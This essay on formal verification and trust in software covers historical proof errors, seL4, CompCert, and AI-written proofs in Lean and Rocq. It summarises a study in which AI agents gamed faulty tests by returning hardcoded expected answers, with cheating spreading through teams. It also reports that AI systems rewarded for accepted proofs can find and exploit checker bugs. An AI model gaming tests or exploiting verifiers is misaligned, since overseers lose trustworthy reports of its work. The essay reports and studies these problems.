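People also make mistakes in proofs they are able to do correctly. In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a program of about 25 lines that arranges text into lines of limited length, along with an informal proof that it was correct. A reviewer found an error the following year. In 1971 Ralph London found three more and published a corrected version with a formal proof. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found another three that London missed. One was that the program didn't print the last word unless a space or line break followed it. Simple test runs would have exposed four of the seven errors.

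Naur's specification, a short description in English, was part of the trouble. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a longer and more careful one, and in 1985 Bertrand Meyer found faults in that too.

Professional mathematicians do no better, according to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its result only after a third group had supported the American one.

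De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof is "only one step in the direction of confidence". Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. A proof about a program gets none of this attention. It can run to dozens of pages without an interesting idea, and nobody will read it for pleasure or sketch it for a colleague. De Millo and colleagues expected that no automatic verifier would ever approve a real program, and noted that London, a supporter of verification, doubted that anyone could build a reliable verifier that worked unsupervised.

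That prediction was wrong, as the Airbus flight control software showed in 2003. The claim that an unread proof can't give anyone confidence also looks wrong now. Nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but software has checked it. London's proof failed because a person had to check it. Even at the time, some readers thought the paper went too far. Lipton (2019) took the title *A Polemical Overreach?* from a colleague of Harry Lewis, the Harvard computer scientist who was including the paper in a collection of classics.

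Two of their other objections have held up better. The first is that someone has to turn an informal requirement into a formal specification, and that step can't be formal. The second is that real specifications are long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill.

The philosopher James Fetzer agreed in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proof couldn't guarantee how software performs, but he rejected the social explanation. A proof can be valid even if nobody reads it, and a whole community can accept a faulty one, as it did with Kempe's. Fetzer objected instead that a proof concerns an abstract machine, while the program runs on a physical one. People can learn only by observation whether a real chip behaves as the axioms describe.

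His point is correct, but a proof can still eliminate errors in the program's logic, which observing the chip can't do. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has a more practical objection, which egdaylight quotes on a blog about Dijkstra. She holds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that verification shows only that two formal models are consistent with each other. Naur's program had faults in both its code and its requirements.

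### How unproved software became reliable

Engineers have never waited for proofs of perfection. De Millo and colleagues observed that requiring engineers to prove a bridge perfect before building it would prevent collapses only because nobody would ever build one. Hoare's 1996 review of the software industry gives figures for how well this approach has worked. Professional programs reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. Yet software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths that a study had reliably attributed to dependence on computers, and most of those ten came from wrong doses in radiation treatment for cancer.

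Hoare compared software errors to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Customers use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways, so the first tests and weeks of use expose most of the errors that matter. In a mature system, a typical remaining error might not recur for 5,000 years. If users still report a hundred new errors of this kind every year, the system must contain about half a million. Correcting each one as it appeared would reduce the error rate by a fifth in a thousand years, so Hoare thought it was often better to leave them alone.

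Programmers also added protection against errors they hadn't found. In telephone exchanges, auditing programs scanned the system's tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. This lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. The resets occasionally lost data, but telephone users didn't notice. Hoare warned against using the same method in air traffic control.

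Critics have pointed to two gaps in this account. A 2020 post on the blog *Surfing Complexity* objects that Hoare mentions operators only as a source of error, although they also keep such systems running. Some of the reliability he credited to software therefore came from the people around it. The other gap is security. An attacker looks for the rare inputs that ordinary customers never try, and can use them to trigger a normally rare bug every day. Regehr knows of no better way out of the cycle of attacks and patches than full verification of security properties, though he says some of these will be very hard to formalise.

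### Intelligence without a proof

The parity argument's conclusion about intelligence follows, even without the first premise, because people are intelligent without having been proved correct. Kempe was an able mathematician although his most famous proof was wrong, and that proof helped him get into the Royal Society. AI systems now provide examples too, since Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without having been proved correct.

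Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem makes this precise for a system that people trust to be accurate. Both apply to the suggestion that a proof might be a precondition for a better kind of intelligence that never errs.

### What safe use requires in addition

The same style of argument shows that some unproved things, such as bridges and most colleagues, are safe to rely on. It doesn't show that a particular unproved AI system is safe, any more than the existence of good drivers shows that a stranger can drive. To show that the system is safe, the parity argument also needs the premise that whatever makes unproved people safe to rely on holds for the system too.

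In 1947, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Turing noted in a lecture that year that such a person can use common sense to judge how accurate her results are. With an electronic computer, he said, "we can no longer rely on common sense", and the bounds on error had to come from "proved inequalities". He also considered repeating a calculation with different rounding each time, but thought such statistical estimates left much in doubt. Although he asked for fair play when people judged a machine's intelligence, he wanted proofs when they relied on its results.

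People are safer to rely on partly because they can be held liable. A surgeon knows she can lose her licence if she is careless. An AI system has no licence or savings to lose, but its developer has something to lose, and courts already hold companies responsible for their products. This gives the developer a reason to be careful, but liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company could pay.

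People also work more slowly than programs. A dishonest clerk can alter only so many records before a colleague notices, but a program with the same permissions can alter all of them in a minute. The operators whom Hoare left out can rescue a failing system only if they have time to act. A company can slow an AI system down by requiring approval for important actions, though it then loses some of the speed it bought the system for.

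People also differ in the mistakes they make. If three reviewers each miss a given kind of fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same 10% miss rate, failing on the same inputs, would all miss it 10% of the time. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and defer to the same experts, but their different experiences probably make their mistakes overlap less.

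Agents can also acquire the same fault from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input. In team experiments, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. These are results for the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the study's 17 experiments:

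| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

Catching cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one went on to cheat. Agents also cheated without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such message.

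Vaid compares this to research on people, who break rules more readily after they see others do so with approval. The result therefore partly supports the view that people and AI agents face the same limits. The study had no human participants, so it can't show that AI agents copy cheating more than people would. But it does show that a large team can provide weak protection when all its members are copies of one model.

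Other results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

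An employer can judge someone by twenty years of their behavior and by how people in general behave. AI models have shorter records because developers replace them within months, and a good record in one setting may count for little in another. In the experiments, the same model that rarely cheated alone cheated almost every time in a team. However, a developer can test a model in thousands of situations and then deploy an exact copy, which nobody can do with a job applicant. Such trials can supply statistical evidence for trust without a proof.

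We don't simply trust people either. Banks require two signatures for large payments, hospitals restrict who may open the drug cabinet, and auditors check accounts they have no reason to suspect. Treating an AI system the same way would mean applying at least the same controls, adjusted for its speed and for the likelihood that its copies fail together. Some of these controls are ordinary programs, which an engineer can prove correct even if she can prove nothing about the model they restrain.

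Requiring a proof could also have stopped the cheating in Vaid's experiments, if the specification was correct. Code that returns a wrong answer for even one input cannot be proved correct, no matter how many teammates have submitted it. But if the specification had contained the same mistake as the test, the requirement would have allowed the cheating program and ruled out the honest one.

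## How much software has been proved correct, and at what cost

Requiring proofs is practical only if people can afford to produce them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) calls formal verification a gold standard that has been too expensive for almost everyone. Two projects from the 2000s show how expensive it was.

### An operating system kernel and a compiler

An error in an operating system's kernel can affect every program on the computer. In 2009, Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone and colleagues announced that they had proved a kernel called seL4 correct. seL4 has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do for each request, then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. It follows that the C code never uses an invalid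 pointer or overruns an array, and that it finishes handling every request.

Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. At the same effort per line of C, proving a million-line program correct would take some 2,300 person-years. The team had designed the kernel to be easy to verify. It ran on a single processor core, mostly ignored signals from devices while it was working, and avoided some features of C.

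While proving that the C code matched a detailed design, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, static analysis and early use had caught only 16 of them. Most were slips, such as typing errors or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translates C correctly. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved this for their own C compiler, CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. They proved that if a C program's behaviour is well defined and CompCert compiles it, the compiled program does only what the C program could do. Leroy reported in 2009 that the work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 14% of those lines were the compiler and 76% the proof, or about five lines of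 proof for each line of the compiler.

In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein proved that the machine code GCC produced for the seL4 kernel matched the kernel's C code, even though GCC itself is unverified.

### What the proofs prevented

Two studies looked for bugs in verified software to see how much the proofs had helped. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generated random C programs. Each program ended by printing a checksum of its variables. The programs avoided everything the C standard leaves undefined, so the checksum had to be the same under every correct compiler. If two compilers gave different checksums, at least one was wrong.

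Over three years, Yang and colleagues used Csmith to find and report more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong code came from parts that its proof didn't cover. After Leroy's team fixed those bugs, Csmith tested CompCert's development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. In the other compilers, Csmith found many errors in the stage that optimises the code, a stage that CompCert's proof covers.

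CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, which leaves fewer places for errors. This may explain part of the difference, but not why CompCert's errors were all in parts the proof didn't cover.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate to keep shared data consistent. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although such errors are common even in mature unverified systems.

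Proofs written by AI seem to give similar protection. lean-zip is a compression library that Claude wrote and proved in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs exposed no memory errors in the library's own code. The tests found two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Claude also ran the tests, on a copy without the theorems so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Regehr (2026), who worked on the Csmith study, compared these results to his own experience with CompCert.

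### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its collaborator Theorem, a formal methods company, avoided much of the work of writing specifications by taking them from existing fuzz tests.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects, using small test programs. A test for a library that reads and writes documents might look like this:

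```
def fuzz_test(data):
    doc = parse(data)
    if doc is not None:
        assert parse(write(doc)) == doc
```

The fuzzer calls `fuzz_test` on one input after another and reports any crash, memory error or failed assertion. Anthropic and Theorem turned such tests into theorems stating that the program exits normally, without any of these failures, for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

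Claude wrote the no-crash proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Rocq's kernel checked them. The article reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks. They come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

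Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing can miss a bug that only rare inputs trigger, but a proof can't succeed while any such input exists. One of the bugs let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, an XML parsing library. Where Claude had to change the code, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so users must install the repair to benefit from the proof.

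The theorems describe compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler, and nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language. But they assume a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the Linux operating system. They cover only programs that run as a single thread and are statically linked, meaning they contain all the library code they use. They don't cover errors caused by faulty hardware. Claude failed to prove some of the tests, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those tests.

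The property is also much weaker than correctness. A useless `parse` function that returned `None` for every input would satisfy the theorem about `fuzz_test`. And each theorem covers only what its test exercises, so a library can still have bugs in functions the test never calls.

Two other proofs from the project concern what a program should do. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib data format. In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences were known edge cases.

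### Proofs for ordinary computers and phones

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, whose instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's. Most Linux programs on those machines use a standard library called glibc. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a Lean proof for an x86 Linux program that uses glibc. The proof covers everything from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

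Much of the difficulty comes from code the programmer didn't write. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. For example, the start-up routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl and 316 in glibc, 45 of them jumps.

The theorem states that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can print in that case. The theorem also assumes one specific processor model and that requests to Linux for memory never fail. The project began in mid-September 2026 and published its first proofs on 30 October, so the framework is at an early stage.

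Google DeepMind has proved much stronger properties of software that people already use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal, without changing it. They verified it as compiled for the ARM processors in most phones. They proved forward secrecy, so someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, so later messages become secure again after a theft. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

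Language models wrote all the code and proofs in Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library. The library has assembly code for six kinds of processor and covers every algorithm used by a popular Python cryptography package. Each Lean proof shows that the code computes what the algorithm's specification requires. It also shows that the running time doesn't depend on secret data, so an attacker can't learn a key by timing the program. The proofs let the developers use assembly code that would be too intricate to trust after an ordinary review.

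### An operating system in 102 days

The result most comparable to seL4 is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed to be verified. Its kernel runs on eight processor cores at once, and devices can interrupt it.

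With several cores, a proof like the one for the summation loop no longer holds, because another core could change `s` between two lines. Checking every possible ordering of the cores' steps would take far too long. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a framework called MachCSL, which uses ownership. A proof about a piece of code may rely only on memory that the code owns, because nothing else can change it. Data that several cores share has a lock and an invariant. A core that takes the lock owns the data until it releases the lock. The proof may assume that the invariant is true when the core takes the lock, but must show that the code makes it true again before releasing the lock. Each function can then have its own proof, which holds whatever the other cores are doing.

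The framework applies this idea to a detailed model of the hardware, including memory, disk and sudden power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that all the kernel's invariants hold in every run of this model. It follows that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that a power failure never leaves the file system inconsistent.

They also proved that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This theorem depends on nearly everything in the kernel, because an error in memory management or in switching between programs could change the output. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it responds.

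The proof of the xv6 kernel is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel. AI agents based on Claude helped write it, and Rocq checked it. But the researchers planned the framework and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

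The theorem also covers unverified programs. A user can run any program in xv6's sandbox, and the proof guarantees that it won't modify any files except those it was given already open. This is close to a real version of the imaginary interpreter `simulate`. The program can still print anything on the screen, however, and the proof doesn't rule out one program reading another's data. That would matter if an AI agent ran on a computer that held someone's passwords.

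### When cost is still an objection

The table compares the effort people put into four of these projects. The figures for 2026 leave out the price of the computing.

| Software | Year | Code | Lines of proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert | 2009 | About 6,000 lines | About 32,000 | About 3 person-years |
| xv6 | 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | About 1.6 million | 102 days, two authors |
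| Libraries in OSS-Fuzz | 2026 | 239 tests from 123 libraries | About 180 million | A few weeks, fifteen authors |

The xv6 proof took two people about seven person-months, if both worked on it every day. The seL4 proof took about 35 times as much work for a kernel of similar size, and both figures include building tools. seL4's proof also shows that every request finishes, while xv6's handles several cores and describes the machine code directly, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a smaller proof, done by hand in July 2025, that every transaction accepted by a blockchain can pay its fees. It took four person-weeks, and the developers now wouldn't be surprised if AI agents could do more than 95% of it.

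Experts still directed most of this work. Nickolai Zeldovich wrote the xv6 proof with one co-author and Anthropic's study with fourteen. A company without such experts would probably pay more, at least until the tools need less guidance. It would also have to pay for repairs to the proof, because a proof about machine code covers one particular binary, which can change whenever a programmer edits the source or updates the compiler.

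How much less work a proof takes now also depends on where the specification comes from. "Never crashes" means the same thing for every program, and thousands of fuzz tests already express it. For a faster version of an existing program, the old version can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* used this approach for translations from Rocq to Lean, with a tool that generates the specification from the original code. Theorem estimated that the 1,276 translations and their proofs would take about 2.75 person-years by hand, compared with about two person-days of human effort with AI. Data formats and cryptographic algorithms have published definitions, and cryptographers had spent decades working out what "secure" should mean before anyone verified Signal.

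For most other requirements, somebody has to write the specification, and that is no easier when proofs take little work. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Keles observes that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026).

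The old objection that proofs cost too much is therefore much weaker for some of the software around an AI system. It would be reasonable to require developers to prove that the code that reads untrusted files never crashes, that the encryption follows its specification, and that the sandbox keeps a model away from the user's files. The objection is still reasonable for large programs with many threads, and for guarantees that a system always responds or never leaks data, which even the xv6 proof leaves out. Proving that a model's advice is harmless has a more basic obstacle than cost, which is that nobody can write down the theorem to be proved.

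## What a machine-checked proof still takes on trust

A program can still fail after a machine has checked the proof that it is correct. The proof depends on its trusted base, which includes the statement of the theorem, the model of the machine, the checker, and any unproved assumptions. People have found faults in all of these.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), discusses a Lean statement much like this one:

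```
∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it, because a statement only has to be well formed until someone offers a proof.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, since a false statement has no valid proof. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI translator received the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ.) The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and is easy to prove. A program's specification can have the same fault, because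 if no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the specification.

Lean code can also prove something other than the main result of the paper it comes with. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, and the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper.

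Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. When the company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a random slip in a definition would probably make the theorem false, as the zero did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove.

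Comparator, a tool that Lean users can download, stops anyone from replacing the theorem unnoticed. The user writes the statement and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes that statement using only those axioms, but someone still has to write the right statement.

### Translating from ordinary language

People increasingly leave this job to AI systems too. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. AI systems also struggle to translate programs. In one benchmark, their models of real systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to model how the data store Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which bore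 little resemblance to Etcd's implementation.

AI reviewers don't reliably catch these mistakes. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked at one book for which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a translated statement without a fatal error.

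Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. In their example, a textbook gives a long list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

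The algebra is trivial but makes sense only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no N, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

Even a working `halts` function wouldn't be enough to settle this. The translator could use it to check, for each n in turn, whether a search for a solution ever stops. If some search never stops, N exists. But if every equation has a solution, the translator would check one n after another without ever reaching an answer. Bastounis and colleagues use the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is about whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, to show that no other method always works either when k is at least 9. Other ambiguities are even harder to settle.

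Lean can accept a wrong translation, so it doesn't help to keep trying until it accepts one. For example, Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the set whose smallest number should be N is empty, and N doesn't exist. Lean's function sets N to 0 anyway, which makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

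The statement Lean checked in this example is true, and Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute that. They object that it isn't what the textbook meant. Their theorem, like Turing's, rules out an algorithm that handles every case, but a person or an AI system can still translate a particular sentence correctly. Software specifications rarely define a number by whether an equation has solutions, so ordinary mistakes in them, such as a missing condition, are probably a bigger problem than this theorem.

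Much of the paper by Bastounis and colleagues is about translating the proof rather than the statement. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), but ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate uses four extra derivatives in the written proof and five in the Lean code. Such differences matter to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, but someone who only wants to know whether a program meets its specification can accept any valid proof.

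### The gap between the model and the machine

The proof for the summation loop assumed unlimited whole numbers, so it did not cover the overflow at n = 65,536. On a machine whose signed 32-bit numbers wrap around, the program returns −2,147,450,880 for that input instead of 2,147,516,416.

A well-known published program had the same kind of bug. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct and tested it in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that Bentley's program had a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had it too. Both calculated the middle position like this:

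```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

In a list of more than about a billion items, `low + high` can exceed the largest 32-bit number and become negative. The program then looks for an item before the start of the list. The bug stayed in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` gives the same middle position without the overflow.

Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program even if they have proved it correct. But tests had also missed this bug for two decades, since hardly anyone in 1986 could have tried a list of a billion items. The proof missed it because it used an unrealistic model of the machine. A proof about 32-bit numbers would have exposed the bug, because the prover would have had to show that `low + high` fits into 32 bits.

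Every model leaves something out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error that fuzzing exposed in Lean's runtime, on which the verified compression library lean-zip depends. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size of an array before it reserves memory. For an enormous request, the total overflowed and wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved far too little. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to that point. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it, because they all assumed the runtime was correct. Lean's developers received a report and a proposed fix.

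Compiled code can also give different results from the definitions used in a proof. Lean lets a proof use compiled code to speed up long calculations, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The security company Trail of Bits found a function for cutting up text whose compiled version gave a different answer from its definition. A contradiction is enough to prove anything, and the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this one to "prove" Fermat's theorem. The error was not in the kernel, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof showed that it relied on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error in about three hours and the mismatch in five days.

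### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was invalid. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions, according to de Moura's post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day (Lean, 2026). The bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic, which was sound.

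This weakens Kleppmann's argument that a hallucinated proof does no damage because the checker will reject it. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a kernel bug. But an AI system that developers reward for getting proofs accepted has a reason to look for such bugs, and several AI models have shown that they can find them. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lean (2026) fixed on 22 July. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and it didn't affect people who checked proofs with Comparator.

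The main protection is a second checker. A finished proof is data, so another program can recheck every step. The most widely used independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. If the two programs have different bugs, a false proof will pass both only if it triggers a bug in each. The table shows how nanoda handled four faults from that summer, three of them taken from Lean's August release notes (2026).

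| Fault in Lean | Fixed | Did it also affect nanoda? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data-type definition (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | No, but an older nanoda accepted the disproof because of a different bug |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Yes |
| Stored results about which expressions are equal | 21 August | No |
| Overflow of a 32-bit counter | 21 August | No |

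OpenAI's internal models found the fault with the stored results, and an OpenAI agent used it to construct two false proofs. The counter that records how many references a program holds to an object could overflow in much the same way as the summation loop, on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Someone could then use the resulting memory corruption to produce a proof of `False`.

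The Collatz disproof got past a version of Bailey's program, nanoda, that was only a week out of date. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to check something else, and the disproof exploited both gaps. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

A second checker also helps less if its author copied code from the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself that can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The checker had the Collatz bug because Carneiro based that part on the official kernel, but Lean's developers believe it doesn't have the faulty test for propositions that affected the other two. By June 2026, Lean (2026) listed at least four kernels and a website where anyone could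 submit another.

Researchers using Claude found seven bugs in another proof checker, Rocq. The bugs matter because Rocq checked the proofs about the xv6 kernel and the 123 open-source libraries. After developers fix a checker, users can run their old proofs through it again.

Checking a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people don't have access to a machine like that, so they have to trust someone else's report that the checker accepted the proof.

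### Why no checker can have the last word

Proving the checker correct as well would take two proofs, one that the kernel follows the rules of its logic and one that those rules never lead to a contradiction.

Proving that a proof assistant's kernel follows its rules is ordinary program verification, with the kernel as the program and the rules as the specification. Gödel's theorems don't prevent this. Lawrence Paulson makes this point in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) because he thinks people have wrongly concluded that no proof assistant can verify its own checker. Carneiro took the first steps towards such a proof for Lean. But a kernel with a bug might accept a false proof of its own correctness, so it's better to check the proof with a different program. That program could have bugs too, and proving it correct takes yet another checker.

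Gödel's second theorem implies that the proof system's rules cannot establish their own consistency. Only a stronger theory can prove them consistent, and then someone has to trust that theory. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that proving the stronger theory consistent requires an even stronger one, and so on without end.

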